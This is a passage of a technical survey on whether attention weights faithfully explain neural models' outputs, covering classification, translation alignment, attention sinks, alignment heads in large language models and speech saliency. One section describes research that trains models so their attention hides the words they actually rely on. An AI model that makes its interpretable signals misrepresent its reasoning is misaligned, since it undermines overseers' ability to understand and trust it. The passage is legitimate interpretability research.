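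In the model as Vashishth and colleagues describe it, the final classifier receives only the weighted sum of the premise's vectors, so the hypothesis can affect the output only through the weights. If the weights are equal, the sum is the same for all three hypotheses, and the model has to give them all the same label, which will be right for one of them.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, provide a check on this explanation. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without showing it the premises. It reached 67.0% on SNLI because the workers' habits left clues, such as "nobody" and "no", which often signalled a contradiction. Always choosing the most common label gave 34.3%. A model that still received the hypothesis should therefore have been able to do far better than 33.9%, even if its attention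 to the premise was useless. The pattern is the same on MultiNLI, where equal weights left 34.5%, close to the 35% for the most common label and well below the 52–54% that Gururangan and colleagues obtained from hypotheses alone.

Vashishth and colleagues also tested a design in which the hypothesis encoder starts from the premise encoder's final state. Its accuracy fell from 78.1% to the same 33.9%. This connection passes information from the premise to the hypothesis, but it gives the hypothesis no other route to the classifier.

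The loss of 41.8 points therefore measures the effect of removing one of the two texts. The model needs attention, but any component that was the only route for the hypothesis would look equally essential. The loss isn't evidence that the premise words with the largest weights decided the label. Weights in this design may even be harder to interpret than a classifier's, because they have to carry information about the hypothesis as well as about which premise words matter. The question-answering models have the same structure, so part of their loss probably has the same cause.

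### Do the largest weights mark the right words?

Vashishth and colleagues also compared the effect on the output of removing the input with the largest attention weight with that of removing a random input. In classification, the difference was small even when the two inputs had very different weights. In paired-text tasks and translation, removing the top input changed the output substantially more. This is better evidence than the shuffling results because both removals leave the rest of the attention intact, so the comparison tests whether inputs with larger weights affect the output more.

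This result is hard to reconcile with the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found in paired-text models of nearly the same design. Both results could be right if attention identifies the few words that matter in a paragraph and ranks the rest almost at random. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that agreement might be strong only for the top words.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people to judge the weights. For IMDb reviews and for bAbI stories, they mixed 100 examples that kept their original weights with 100 that had shuffled weights. Annotators decided whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the model's prediction, and agreed closely with one another.

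| Dataset and weights | Correct, words relevant | Correct, words irrelevant | Wrong, words relevant | Wrong, words irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, original | 79.5% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| IMDb, shuffled | 9.5% | 74.5% | 2.5% | 13.5% |
| bAbI, original | 97% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| bAbI, shuffled | 9.5% | 14.5% | 12.5% | 63.5% |

With the original attention weights, the top-weighted words usually looked relevant in both tasks. Shuffling the weights made the top words look irrelevant in both, but accuracy fell much further on bAbI, the paired-text task (from 98% to 24%), than on IMDb, the classification task (from 91% to 84%). Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning in the paired-text task, although judgements of relevance measure only plausibility.

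The shuffled examples offer some support for that conclusion. Shuffling sometimes put large weights on relevant words by chance. When this happened on bAbI, the model was right 43% of the time, compared with 19% when the top words were irrelevant. On IMDb the figures were 79% and 85%, so the relevance of the top words made no clear difference. These groups are small (22 of the 100 shuffled bAbI examples and 12 of the IMDb ones), but they link success to the particular words attended to, which the overall fall in accuracy doesn't.

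### Shuffling and fixing the weights of transformers

In the transformers that Vashishth and colleagues tested, shuffling the attention weights damaged classification too, so the contrast between tasks largely disappeared. They used BERT for classification and paired-text tasks and a standard transformer for translation, and shuffled the weights in more and more layers. In the translation model, shuffling the weights in the first decoder layer or the cross-attention did the most damage.

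Their explanation is that the gate argument doesn't apply to self-attention, because the weights for one token depend on that token's own query as well as on the other tokens' keys. This is correct, but it undermines a simple division of tasks by the number of texts. A film review given to BERT is a single text, yet each of its tokens supplies a different query. If weights that depend on two changing vectors are enough to make attention explanatory, BERT's attention should also be explanatory in sentiment classification. Otherwise, the argument doesn't show that attention is explanatory in paired-text tasks.

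Shuffling can also damage a transformer for reasons that have little to do with the particular text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) used a gentler intervention in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* They replaced each head's attention weights with that head's average over many texts, and used the same average for every input. They tested BERT and two related encoders, leaving the rest of each encoder unchanged and training a small classifier on the token vectors from all layers. Replacing the weights in every head reduced performance by only 8% on average, and replacing them in half of the heads usually made little difference.

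The averages preserved much of what the heads normally did. In RoBERTa, one of the encoders, about 90% of the averaged patterns had each token attend mostly to itself or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on special tokens. Shuffling destroys such patterns, so a large loss after shuffling doesn't show that the model needed weights computed for that particular text.

Hassid and colleagues' results for the smaller RoBERTa model also allow a fairer comparison between tasks, because both texts of a pair can reach the classifier regardless of the attention weights. SST-2 is the sentiment task, CoLA involves judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and MNLI is another name for MultiNLI.

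| Task | Texts | Original weights | Average weights | Each token attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (accuracy) | one | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| CoLA (correlation) | one | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| MNLI (accuracy) | two | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

With average weights, the paired-text task (MNLI) lost more than sentiment classification (SST-2) did, but it stayed far above the 0.35 that always guessing the most common label would give. The recurrent models' collapse to chance was therefore a result of their design. As a share of the score above guessing, the losses were roughly 10% for SST-2, 21% for MNLI and 34% for CoLA, which tests grammar. Judging grammar presumably depends on how words relate to one another, while a few strong words can often settle the sentiment of a review. On this evidence, the number of input texts is a poor guide to how much a transformer depends on attention.

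In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained transformers whose attention was random and stayed fixed throughout training. Each layer mixed the tokens in the same way for every input, and only the rest of the network could learn. This is the closest transformer counterpart to Vashishth and colleagues' models with random attention weights throughout training.

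On Yelp reviews, the model with random mixing scored 92.56%, slightly better than the ordinary transformer's 90.55%. It could also add two ten-digit numbers perfectly. But on a retrieval task that listed up to 30 pairs of keys and values, repeated one key at the end and required the matching value, its accuracy was 11.24%, compared with 100% for the ordinary transformer. It was also clearly worse at predicting the next word in ordinary text.

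Addition needs two inputs, but the digits to combine are always in the same places. In the retrieval task, the right value may be anywhere, and a model with fixed mixing cannot shift its attention there. Dong and colleagues suggest using success with fixed mixing to test whether a task requires a model to reason from its context. That seems a better criterion than the number of input texts, and it groups sentiment classification with arithmetic rather than with retrieval.

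A third version kept the matrices that produce queries and keys at their random starting values, but still let the weights vary with the input. It scored 97.01% on retrieval. The task requires attention that responds to the content of the input, but it doesn't require training the query and key matrices. Like the other results from training with altered weights, this shows which tasks need attention, but not how well any particular weight explains an output.

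### Looking for other weights that give the same translation

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) extended the search for alternative attention weights to translation. They used a recurrent German-English model and changed its attention for one output word at a time, without letting the change affect later words. They reasoned that if the model still produced the same word when a different source word had the highest weight, the original weights could not justify its choice.

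The changes were shuffling the weights, making them equal and removing the largest one. The last two rows of the table show changes that left the top word in place. Function words here include words such as "the" and "of", punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker. All other words are content words.

| Change to the weights | Function words preserved | Content words preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a new top word | 33% | 6% |
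| All equal | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| Only the top word kept | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight kept, others equal | 86% | 86% |

About two thirds of the output was function words, so at least one of the three changes preserved just over half of all output words. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions. They treat their figures as a minimum because a wider search might find more alternatives.

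Their results for content words look much better for attention than that conclusion suggests. Removing the largest weight changed the output 85% of the time, and keeping only the top source word preserved it 83% of the time, so the top word was usually both necessary and sufficient. By contrast, removing the most heavily weighted sentence from Serrano and Smith's classifiers changed the label in at most 16% of texts. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a translation model chooses from 50,000 words and switching to a synonym counts as a change, whereas a classifier has only a few labels.

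Function words are less of a problem for attention as an explanation than they first appear, because many can be predicted from the words already written, as "gentlemen" can after "ladies and". With altered attention, the model preserved the end-of-sentence marker 94% of the time, and Moradi and colleagues cite earlier work that found units in such networks that track length. The content words that were preserved most often included "bit", "course" and "fact", which are easy to predict after "a little", "of" and "in". But the model still needed some information from the source sentence. When the researchers set all its attention weights to zero, it preserved no content words and only 9% of function words, all of them commas.

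A plot of source attention can easily mislead when the source contributed little to the choice of an output word, because the plot has to highlight something anyway. How much the source explains an output word varies from word to word, so no single verdict on attention in translation can be right for all of them.

Moradi and colleagues give an example of a content word with two apparently contradictory explanations. The model translates "verfügbar" as "accessible" while attending mostly to "verfügbar". It still produces "accessible" when that word gets no attention and "alle" ("everyone") gets most of it. But "alle" comes directly before "verfügbar" in the German sentence, and the encoder reads in both directions, so the vector at "alle" may well contain information about "verfügbar". The decoder could be using the same word in both cases, through different positions. Attention weights would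 then still describe which vectors the decoder used, but they wouldn't be a guide to which words mattered.

One can object, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did for classifiers, that no trained model would produce these altered weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) answered this in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* by training models to put little attention on chosen words. They added the penalty $-\lambda \log(1 - a)$ to the training objective, where $a$ is the total attention weight on those words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is about $2.3\lambda$ at $a = 0.9$ and about $0.1\lambda$ at $a = 0.1$.

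In one single-label task, models identified the gender of a biography's subject, and pronouns alone determined the right answer. With ordinary training, 96.8% of the attention went to the pronouns. With the penalty, a recurrent model put almost no attention on them and was still right every time. Pruthi and colleagues also applied the method to English-German translation on Multi30k. At each step, they penalized attention to the source word that alignment software had matched to the output word. Across their classification and generation tasks, they could usually redirect attention with surprisingly little loss of performance.

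This limits what can be concluded from the drop in performance on Multi30k in Vashishth and colleagues' experiments. A translation model trained with equal weights does much worse, so it benefits from selecting positions, but it need not select the position of the word it is translating. Pruthi and colleagues found that recurrent connections let information move to neighbouring positions. When they blocked this movement, models tended to enlarge the forbidden words' vectors to make up for their small weights. Ordinary training does not penalise attention to the obvious word, so these models show that attention weights can obscure which words a model uses, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary models.

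### Redistributing attention in generative language models

In a July 2026 study, Dangal and Shakya tested whether extra attention to function words would help generative models retain their context. They added a constant to the attention scores of all function words before the softmax, in every layer and head. The largest constant, 2, multiplies a function word's weight by about 7.4 before the softmax normalizes the weights.

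After rescaling, the confirmed rise in attention was only 16–24%, and it brought no overall benefit. OPT-1.3B, the model with mixed results, improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones. A larger LLaMA model appeared to get worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through the information in their vectors, and that the amount of attention they receive is mostly a by-product. Their evidence is that inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random content words. At a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007 and the random words lowered it by 0.029. But the random words were also inserted at random places, so their placement may explain part of the difference.

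A second experiment tested retrieval directly by giving the model four invented facts, each about a person with a rare name, and then a cue for one of them. The model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. With the target fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and the one-billion-parameter LLaMA in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya also found that average attention fell by 82% in OPT and by 90% in LLaMA between 5 and 80 tokens back, so OPT's attention faded less and it retrieved better at long range. This contradicts their claim that the retrieval result is the opposite of what one would predict from attention.

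The results within each model are harder to reconcile with the idea that average attention limits retrieval. As the target moved from 10 to 80 tokens back, success rose from 36% to 84% in OPT and from 35.5% to 58.5% in LLaMA, even though attention fell steeply. But the spacing between the facts also grew, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The attention figures are also averages over all layers and heads, so a few heads that kept attending to the right name would barely affect them.

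## Attention compared with word alignments in translation

In translation, researchers can check whether attention falls on the right words. Changing the attention weights shows only whether the model depends on them, and for most other tasks nobody can say where attention should fall. But a bilingual reader can mark which German word an English word translates without knowing anything about the model, and researchers can compare the attention weights with those marks.

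Older statistical translation systems used word alignments to learn which phrases translate which, and annotators marked the alignments in test sentences by hand to check the programs that produced them. Neural models don't need this alignment step. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) shows the attention of a model that translates "history is a great teacher" into German. When the model writes "ist", most of the weight is on "is", although nobody trained it to align words.

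### Alignment error rate

Annotators divide their links into sure ones, $S$, and possible ones, $P$, which include the sure ones. If a method proposes a set of links $A$, its alignment error rate, as defined by Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, is

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

A lower rate is better, and researchers usually give it in percent. Suppose a model translates "Vielen Dank für Ihren Bericht." as "Thank you for your report." The annotators mark four sure links (thank–Dank, for–für, your–Ihren and report–Bericht) and one more possible link, you–Dank. Researchers usually get links from attention by matching each translated word with the source token that has the largest weight. Suppose this gives all the right links except that it matches "for" with the German full stop. If we ignore the English full stop, the method proposes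 five links, of which three are sure and four are either sure or possible. The error rate is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4), or about 22%.

Taking only the largest weight for each translated word ignores how large that weight is, so 0.9 counts the same as 0.3. The method also links every translated word to a source word, even if it has no counterpart in the source. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2019) mentions that annotators of some test sets assigned such words to a special null token.

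Another difficulty is that a model's own translation rarely matches the one the annotators marked up. Researchers therefore use forced decoding, in which they feed the model the human translation word by word and record its attention at each step, even when the model would have produced a different word.

### From attention pictures to scores

Attention was first used in translation as a kind of alignment. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) plotted the attention weights of a recurrent English-French model in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* and called them soft alignments. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", its attention jumped ahead to "Area" for "zone" and then moved back one word at a time.

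They also argued that attention should sometimes differ from a word alignment. Given "the man" and "l'homme", an aligner would link "the" to "l'" and "man" to "homme". But a translator has to look at "man" before choosing among "le", "la", "les" and "l'", and the model did attend to both words. Other departures from word alignment are harder to defend. Li points out that in the same picture, "said" has nearly equal weights for "dit" and for a punctuation mark.

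Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often attention agreed with word alignments in recurrent models for six language directions. They had no human alignments of the models' output, so they used fast-align, a statistical alignment program, and counted how often it linked an output word to the source word with the most attention.

| Direction | Top word matches | Attention on the matching words |
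|---|---|---|
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In Koehn and Knowles's German-English example, all the links were off by one position, yet the translations were good. They knew of no intuitive explanation, and had seen the same thing with other training data. Since the encoder reads in both directions, a decoder could learn to get information about a word from the position next to it, as Moradi and colleagues' model may have done with "alle" and "verfügbar". Agreement between attention and word alignments was 62 percentage points lower for German-English than for English-German, although the task, type of network and test were the same.

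A model can also translate a single word well when its attention doesn't match the human alignment. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared how far attention differed from the human alignment with how badly the model predicted the word. According to Li, the two were closely correlated for nouns and less so for verbs, although the model predicted verbs more accurately on average. Ghader and Monz conclude that attention also covers context words that influence the translation. Koehn and Knowles suggest that these may include a verb's subject and object, which can show which sense of the verb is meant.

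### Weights that come before the word

A more basic problem, according to Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, is that the model computes its attention weights before it chooses the output word. Two candidate words therefore get the same weights even if they correspond to different source words.

A sentence in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's study begins "Herr Kommissar", which the human translator rendered as "Commissioner", while the model preferred to begin with "Mr". The attention weights at the first step are identical for both English words, so they can't match "Commissioner" to "Kommissar" and "Mr" to "Herr". Attention can at best show what information the model gathered for its choice, not why it preferred one word over the other.

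Ding and colleagues instead used a saliency map that depends on the chosen word. For source word $s_i$ with embedding $W_{s_i}$ (the vector that represents the word at the model's input) and output word $t_j$, the score is

$$\psi(s_i, t_j) = \frac{\partial p(t_j)}{\partial W_{s_i}} \cdot W_{s_i}$$

The score is large when strengthening the source word's embedding would make the output word more probable, and negative when it would make it less so. Because gradients can be erratic, the score was also averaged over 30 copies of the input with random noise added. The table shows error rates for German-English. For the last two columns, the models generated their own translations, and automatic alignment programs supplied the reference links.

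| Model | Attention | Single gradient | Smoothed gradient | Attention, own translation | Smoothed gradient, own translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 27.4 | 13.7 |
| LSTM | 42.8 | 47.5 | 31.4 | 33.6 | 20.5 |
| Transformer | 53.4 | 77.7 | 36.4 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

All three networks had learned more about word correspondences than their attention showed. The transformer's attention was slightly more concentrated than that of the other two but the least like an alignment, so it often put high weight on the wrong words by this standard. Ding and colleagues averaged the heads of the transformer's final layer, which is an unfavourable choice.

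The gradient results give little reason to treat saliency as the ground truth for judging attention. Without smoothing, the same saliency formula produced much worse alignments than attention did for the transformer. Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment to rank saliency methods, because the right alignment is often ambiguous and they could not separate the model's errors from the method's.

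Splitting words into pieces also seems to affect how well attention matches word alignments. Ghader and Monz found that a recurrent model's attention came close to GIZA++, the standard statistical alignment program, while Ding and colleagues found a wide gap (42.8 against 21.0). Ding and colleagues attributed most of the difference between the two findings to their own model's use of word pieces, which Ghader and Monz had deliberately avoided.

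### Reading the weights at the input or the output

At each step, a translation decoder takes the previous word of the translation as input and outputs the next one. For example, when translating the German "ein Schüler", it takes "a" as input and outputs "student". The attention weights at this step could reflect the alignment of either English word. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the early layers of their translation model attended to the German counterpart of the input word (here "ein"), and the later layers to the counterpart of the output word ("Schüler").

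Attention weights can be scored as word alignments in two ways. In the output setting, the weights at each step count as links for the word the model is producing. In the input setting, they count as links for the word it has just received. Switching from the output setting to the input setting cut the best layer's alignment error rate from 47.7 to 29.8.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà built on this work using the same model design, a six-layer transformer with four heads per layer. They trained it on 1.9 million German-English sentence pairs from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and tested it on 508 hand-aligned pairs. The table combines both studies' results. "Vector lengths" means that Kobayashi and colleagues ranked the source tokens by the length of the weighted vector. "End tokens masked" means that Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored attention to the full stop and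 the end-of-sentence marker.

| Source of the links | Output setting | Input setting |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, mean error over the layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Raw weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Vector lengths, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Raw weights, end tokens masked | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| End tokens masked, heads weighted by importance | 38.5 | 22.1 |
| GIZA++ | 21.0 | 21.0 |

GIZA++ appears in both columns because it aligns two finished sentences and has no input or output step.

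Error rates for raw weights alone range from about 30 to 68 within one task and one model design. Some of that range depends on hindsight, since "best layer" means the layer that matched the human links best. In the input setting, Kobayashi and colleagues could avoid this by picking the layer with the longest weighted vectors, which also scored 25.0. The same rule gave 83.0 in the output setting. They don't explain the difference, but it is probably because the rule picks an early layer, whose links belong to the previous word. Choosing a single head by the same rule gave error rates of 23.6 to 25.7 in four of five trained models and 77.5 in the fifth.

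The input setting is also less useful for explaining the model's predictions. Finding "ein" after the model has written "a" shows that the model can locate the counterpart of a word it already has, but gives little evidence of why "student" comes next. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore base their analysis on the output setting, despite its higher error rates. The output setting has a weakness under forced decoding, because the model may have been about to write a different word from the one the annotators aligned.

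### An end token that shuts off the source

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that 60.6% of the mistakes in the output setting involved words whose largest weight was on the full stop or the end-of-sentence marker, neither of which translates anything. In the input setting, the share was 38.7%.

Their explanation starts from the two sources of information in a translation model. The decoder's vector $s_t$ already represents the translation so far. Cross-attention adds a weighted sum of value vectors from the source, which for a single head amounts to

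$$s_t + \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

When information from the source isn't needed, a head can use an end token with a near-zero value vector as an attention sink. Suppose the value vector of "Kollegen" has length 5 and that of the end token has length 0. If the head puts 0.9 of its weight on "Kollegen" and 0.1 on the end token, the source contributes a vector of length 4.5. If the weights are reversed, the contribution has length 0.5, and the decoder's existing state stays mostly unchanged.

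Measurements fit this explanation. In the model that Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined most closely, the value vector of the end marker was close to zero in every head. In each of five training runs from different random starts, the value vector of either the end marker or the full stop shrank in this way, with the full stop used in one run. The need for such a token therefore recurs, but which token the model uses seems to depend on chance during training.

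To see when the model relied on the source, they added small amounts of noise to the embeddings of the source words, left the translated words alone, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. Then they added noise to the translated words and left the source words alone. They also used smoothed gradients to find which of the earlier translated words mattered.

The main example contains the greeting "liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen", which the model translates as "ladies and gentlemen". When the next word was "gentlemen", the words already translated contributed heavily, especially "ladies". Cross-attention went mostly to the end tokens, and the vector it added was short. Together, the attention weights and value vectors show that the model was completing a stock phrase. Someone who read the heatmap alone as an alignment would see a mistake, since "gentlemen" should align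 with "Kollegen".

Other words in the sentence followed the same pattern. The word "by" depended mostly on "begin" earlier in the translation, and "for" on "thanking". The model splits the surname "Burtone" into three pieces. The first piece came almost entirely from the German, because nothing in the English could predict the name. The later pieces still relied heavily on the German but also drew on the piece before.

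Across the test set, Ferrando and Costa-jussà counted how often words of each type gave more than half of their attention to the end tokens. The share was 49.1% for prepositions and similar words, 33.9% for particles, 12.4% for verbs and 6.8% for numbers. They conclude that function words do this more often, but only some of their figures fit that conclusion. Determiners (9.4%) and auxiliary verbs (4.5%) are also function words, and their shares were much lower than that of nouns (24%). How predictable a word is from the preceding words is probably closer to the real cause than its type.

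Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero's earlier results also support this mechanism, since attention looked much more like an alignment when the network had to get every word from the source. They added an extra attention layer to a transformer and trained it to predict each translated word. According to Li, this layer had no self-attention and no connection that bypassed attention to the source, so it couldn't rely on the words already translated. With both translation directions combined, averaging all of the ordinary transformer's attention gave an error rate of 50.9, while the extra layer gave 27.1.

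### Alignment error and faithfulness

An incorrect alignment can thus still show what the model used. A correct alignment can be misleading, as it would be if a model put all its attention weight on "Kollegen" but predicted "gentlemen" from the preceding words "ladies and". A word alignment describes a relation between two sentences, so it stays the same whichever model or person produced the translation. Faithfulness depends on how a particular model made its prediction, so it may differ between two models that produce identical translations.

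GIZA++ has the lowest error rate in the table above, but it has no access to the translation model, so its links can't explain how that model works. A low error rate for attention doesn't guarantee that the weights explain the model's output either. One method in Li's survey trains a transformer with alignments from GIZA++ and reaches an error rate of 16.0. Ferrando and Costa-jussà describe it as supervising a single attention head. The rest of the network doesn't have to use that head's weights when it predicts a word.

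Alignment error still gives some evidence about faithfulness. The model can only get the first piece of a name like "Burtone" from the source sentence, so attention that missed the name would be hard to reconcile with the output. But an average over all words mixes such words with ones that don't depend on the source, for which alignment error is misleading.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà's evidence supports the claim that heavy attention to an end token signals low reliance on the source. They also call cross-attention well suited to explaining translation models, which their evidence doesn't fully support. It doesn't show that ordinary source words with larger weights have more influence than those with smaller weights. Testing that would require removing source words one at a time and comparing the effects with the weights.

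Their masking experiment gives reason for some caution. If attention to the end tokens caused 60.6% of the errors, and the next-largest weight had always pointed to the right word, masking should have cut the error rate from 47.7 to roughly 19, but it fell only to 39.3. Some of the affected words may have had no counterpart, but in many cases the next-largest weight evidently pointed to a wrong word too.

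The proposed cause also lacks a direct test. Noise and gradients show which inputs the output is sensitive to, but the noise was only 1% of each embedding's length, and neither method is strong evidence of what would happen if a word were missing. Masking changed only how the researchers read the weights, and the model still used them unmasked. A stronger test would block the end tokens while the model is translating, to see whether it then gets predictable words such as "gentlemen" wrong or brings unneeded material from the source into them. Moradi and colleagues did intervene on a recurrent model. Removing the largest weight preserved function words far more often than content words, which is consistent with the proposed cause. The detailed evidence comes from one language pair and a small model, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà name more language pairs and multilingual models as future work.

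### Alignment heads in large language models

Large language models now do much of the translation work, and most of them have only self-attention. Where a head gets no useful information from the source, it can therefore attend directly to the words already translated. It may also put excess attention on the start marker, which then acts as an attention sink.

In every language model they studied, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026, *Token Alignment Heads*) found attention heads that still link each translated token to its source token. These were a small fraction of all heads and largely the same across language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect. The older alignment studies lacked this kind of causal evidence, but it applies to the heads as a whole, not to the attention weights behind a particular word.

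Searching for heads by their effect on the output, instead of by their attention pattern, finds heads with other functions. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave models a few example translations, then corrupted them by either translating them into various wrong languages or pairing each source sentence with an unrelated one. They restored one head's normal output at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct next token recovered. Fewer than 1% of heads made a marked difference. The heads that restored the target language were mostly different from those that restored the meaning of the task.

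Such a head may signal that the output should be in Hindi, for example, and be indispensable without ever pointing to a particular source word. Lasnier and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the outputs of Liu, Han and colleagues' alignment heads form a useful representation of the translation task. The two kinds of head overlap somewhat, however. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, used a related method that traces effects along paths through the network and found that some of the heads crucial for translation concentrate on source-language tokens.

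Alignment heads are already used in live translation, where a system has to decide when it has heard enough to commit to the next word. Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, use attention to make this decision. Their system transcribes English speech and has the language model Gemma-4 draft up to 16 tokens of translation. It reads the attention of eight heads, chosen for each language pair because they matched word alignments best. It accepts the draft word by word until the source word with the most attention is one the speaker hasn't finished, with a margin of one word. *DOA* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that take in audio directly.

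With a delay of about two seconds, Fuxa and Macháček's system scored 28.8 BLEU for English-German, compared with 22.4 for the baseline from the organisers of a shared competition. For English-Chinese it scored 36.0, below the baseline's 40.9. The systems differ in more than their use of attention, so these scores don't isolate its contribution. The rule for deciding whether to wait also needs only a rough location in the source, so a weight that lands on the word before the right one would lower an alignment score but often lead to the same decision.

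Even in these selected heads, an average of 81% of the attention went to parts of the prompt other than the source, such as the instruction and the translation so far, and only 17% went to the source sentence. The rule works because it ignores the rest and looks for the peak within the source. It is therefore good at finding a word's counterpart but doesn't reliably show whether the model needed one, which was the question that the end tokens raised. Fuxa and Macháček included an optional minimum for the share of attention on source words already spoken, but left it off in their official runs, so their results don't show whether that share is related to how much a word depends on the source.

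Fuxa and Macháček chose their heads using alignments from another language model, GPT-5-mini, instead of human ones. The choice of aligner may not matter much for picking heads. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which ranked heads for retrieving information across languages, replacing one aligning model with another left 48 of the top 50 heads for Chinese unchanged. But a human check of 50 English-Chinese examples in the same study found that the aligner sometimes linked text to the source passage even though that text translated nothing in it. Words without a source counterpart are among those for which alignment and influence are most likely to differ, so a standard with false links for these words would penalize a model for correctly ignoring the source.

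## Attention compared with measured importance in speech recognition and summarization

Like translation models, speech recognition and summarization models generate their output one token at a time while attending to a source. A transcript follows its source even more closely than a translation does, because it keeps the speaker's word order. A summary can condense several sentences into one and use words that aren't in the article. If attention weights explain translations because each output word has a counterpart in the source, they should explain transcripts at least as well and summaries less well.

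### What speech systems already use attention for

Developers of speech systems often assume that cross-attention shows where in a recording a word came from. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, was built to give start and end times for whole segments, so other tools use its attention weights to calculate times for single words. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) explicitly states the underlying assumption that these weights show which 25-millisecond stretches of audio were important for the current token.

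The weights are spread out and don't always move forward in time, so these tools clean them up with dynamic time warping. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) explains that this algorithm aligns the tokens with the audio along the path that collects the most attention without going backwards. *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (2025) first selects heads whose attention resembles an alignment and averages them, so the method can tolerate a few badly chosen heads.

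Because the algorithm imposes the right order, it can produce reasonable word times from fairly poor attention. The usual tests are also lenient. Zolkepli (2026) points out in *Where Words Begin and End* that they have mostly allowed timestamp errors of 200 milliseconds or more, about the length of a short word.

Live translation systems, such as Fuxa and Macháček's, also use attention to decide when to wait for more speech. *AlignAtt* (Papi, Turchi and Negri, 2023) introduced the original method, which relies on cross-attention. It improved translations by 2 BLEU points over earlier methods and cut the delay by 0.5 to 0.8 seconds across eight language pairs. *Attention-Based Adaptive Policies for Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation* (Tăsădan, Tomanová and colleagues, 2026) presents two newer rules, one of which gained up to 4.0 BLEU points over other rules and saved almost a second.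 These results show that attention is good enough to locate words in time, but not that the audio with the most attention determined the word.

### Comparing attention with saliency maps

Papi and colleagues tested that assumption in 2025. They trained three models with 125 to 878 million parameters. The base model only transcribes English, while the small and large models transcribe and translate English and Italian. They tested the models on about nine hours of recorded speeches from the European Parliament.

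The saliency maps come from SPES, a method that works on the spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. SPES divides the spectrogram into regions, blanks each region with a probability of one half, and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities for each token change. It does this 20,000 times and combines the results into a score for each point in the spectrogram. On a single graphics processor, this took about 27 hours for the base model and six to eight days for the large one. Producing the transcripts took a few minutes, and the model computes the attention weights in the process, so using attention instead would save nearly all of that time if it gave the same results.

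Attention has no frequency axis, so Papi and colleagues reduced each saliency map to one score per time step by keeping the highest value. They rescaled the attention at each time step to limit the effect of attention sinks, then correlated the two sets of scores. The table shows the results for the base model.

| Attention used | Correlation with input saliency |
|---|---|
| First layer, average of its heads | 0.111 |
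| Third layer, average of its heads | 0.443 |
| Best single head | 0.521 |
| Sixth (last) layer, average of its heads | 0.588 |
| Average of all layers and heads | 0.577 |

The individual heads of the last layer had correlations between 0.322 and 0.517, and their average had a higher correlation than any of them. Averaging can help even though it blends different patterns, probably because each head misses different parts of the relevant audio and the other heads fill some of the gaps. Cohen-Wang and colleagues go further and learn how much each head should count.

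The early layers may score low for the same reason as in text translation, where early layers attended to the source word matching the decoder's latest input instead of the one matching its next output.

### Recognition against translation

The small and large models each transcribe and translate speech, and the researchers read attention the same way for both tasks, which allows a comparison that is rare in this debate. With attention averaged over all layers and heads, transcribing English gave correlations of 0.633 (small) and 0.621 (large), while translating Italian speech into English gave 0.485 and 0.492. Transcribing Italian and translating English into Italian gave nearly equal correlations, from 0.54 to 0.55.

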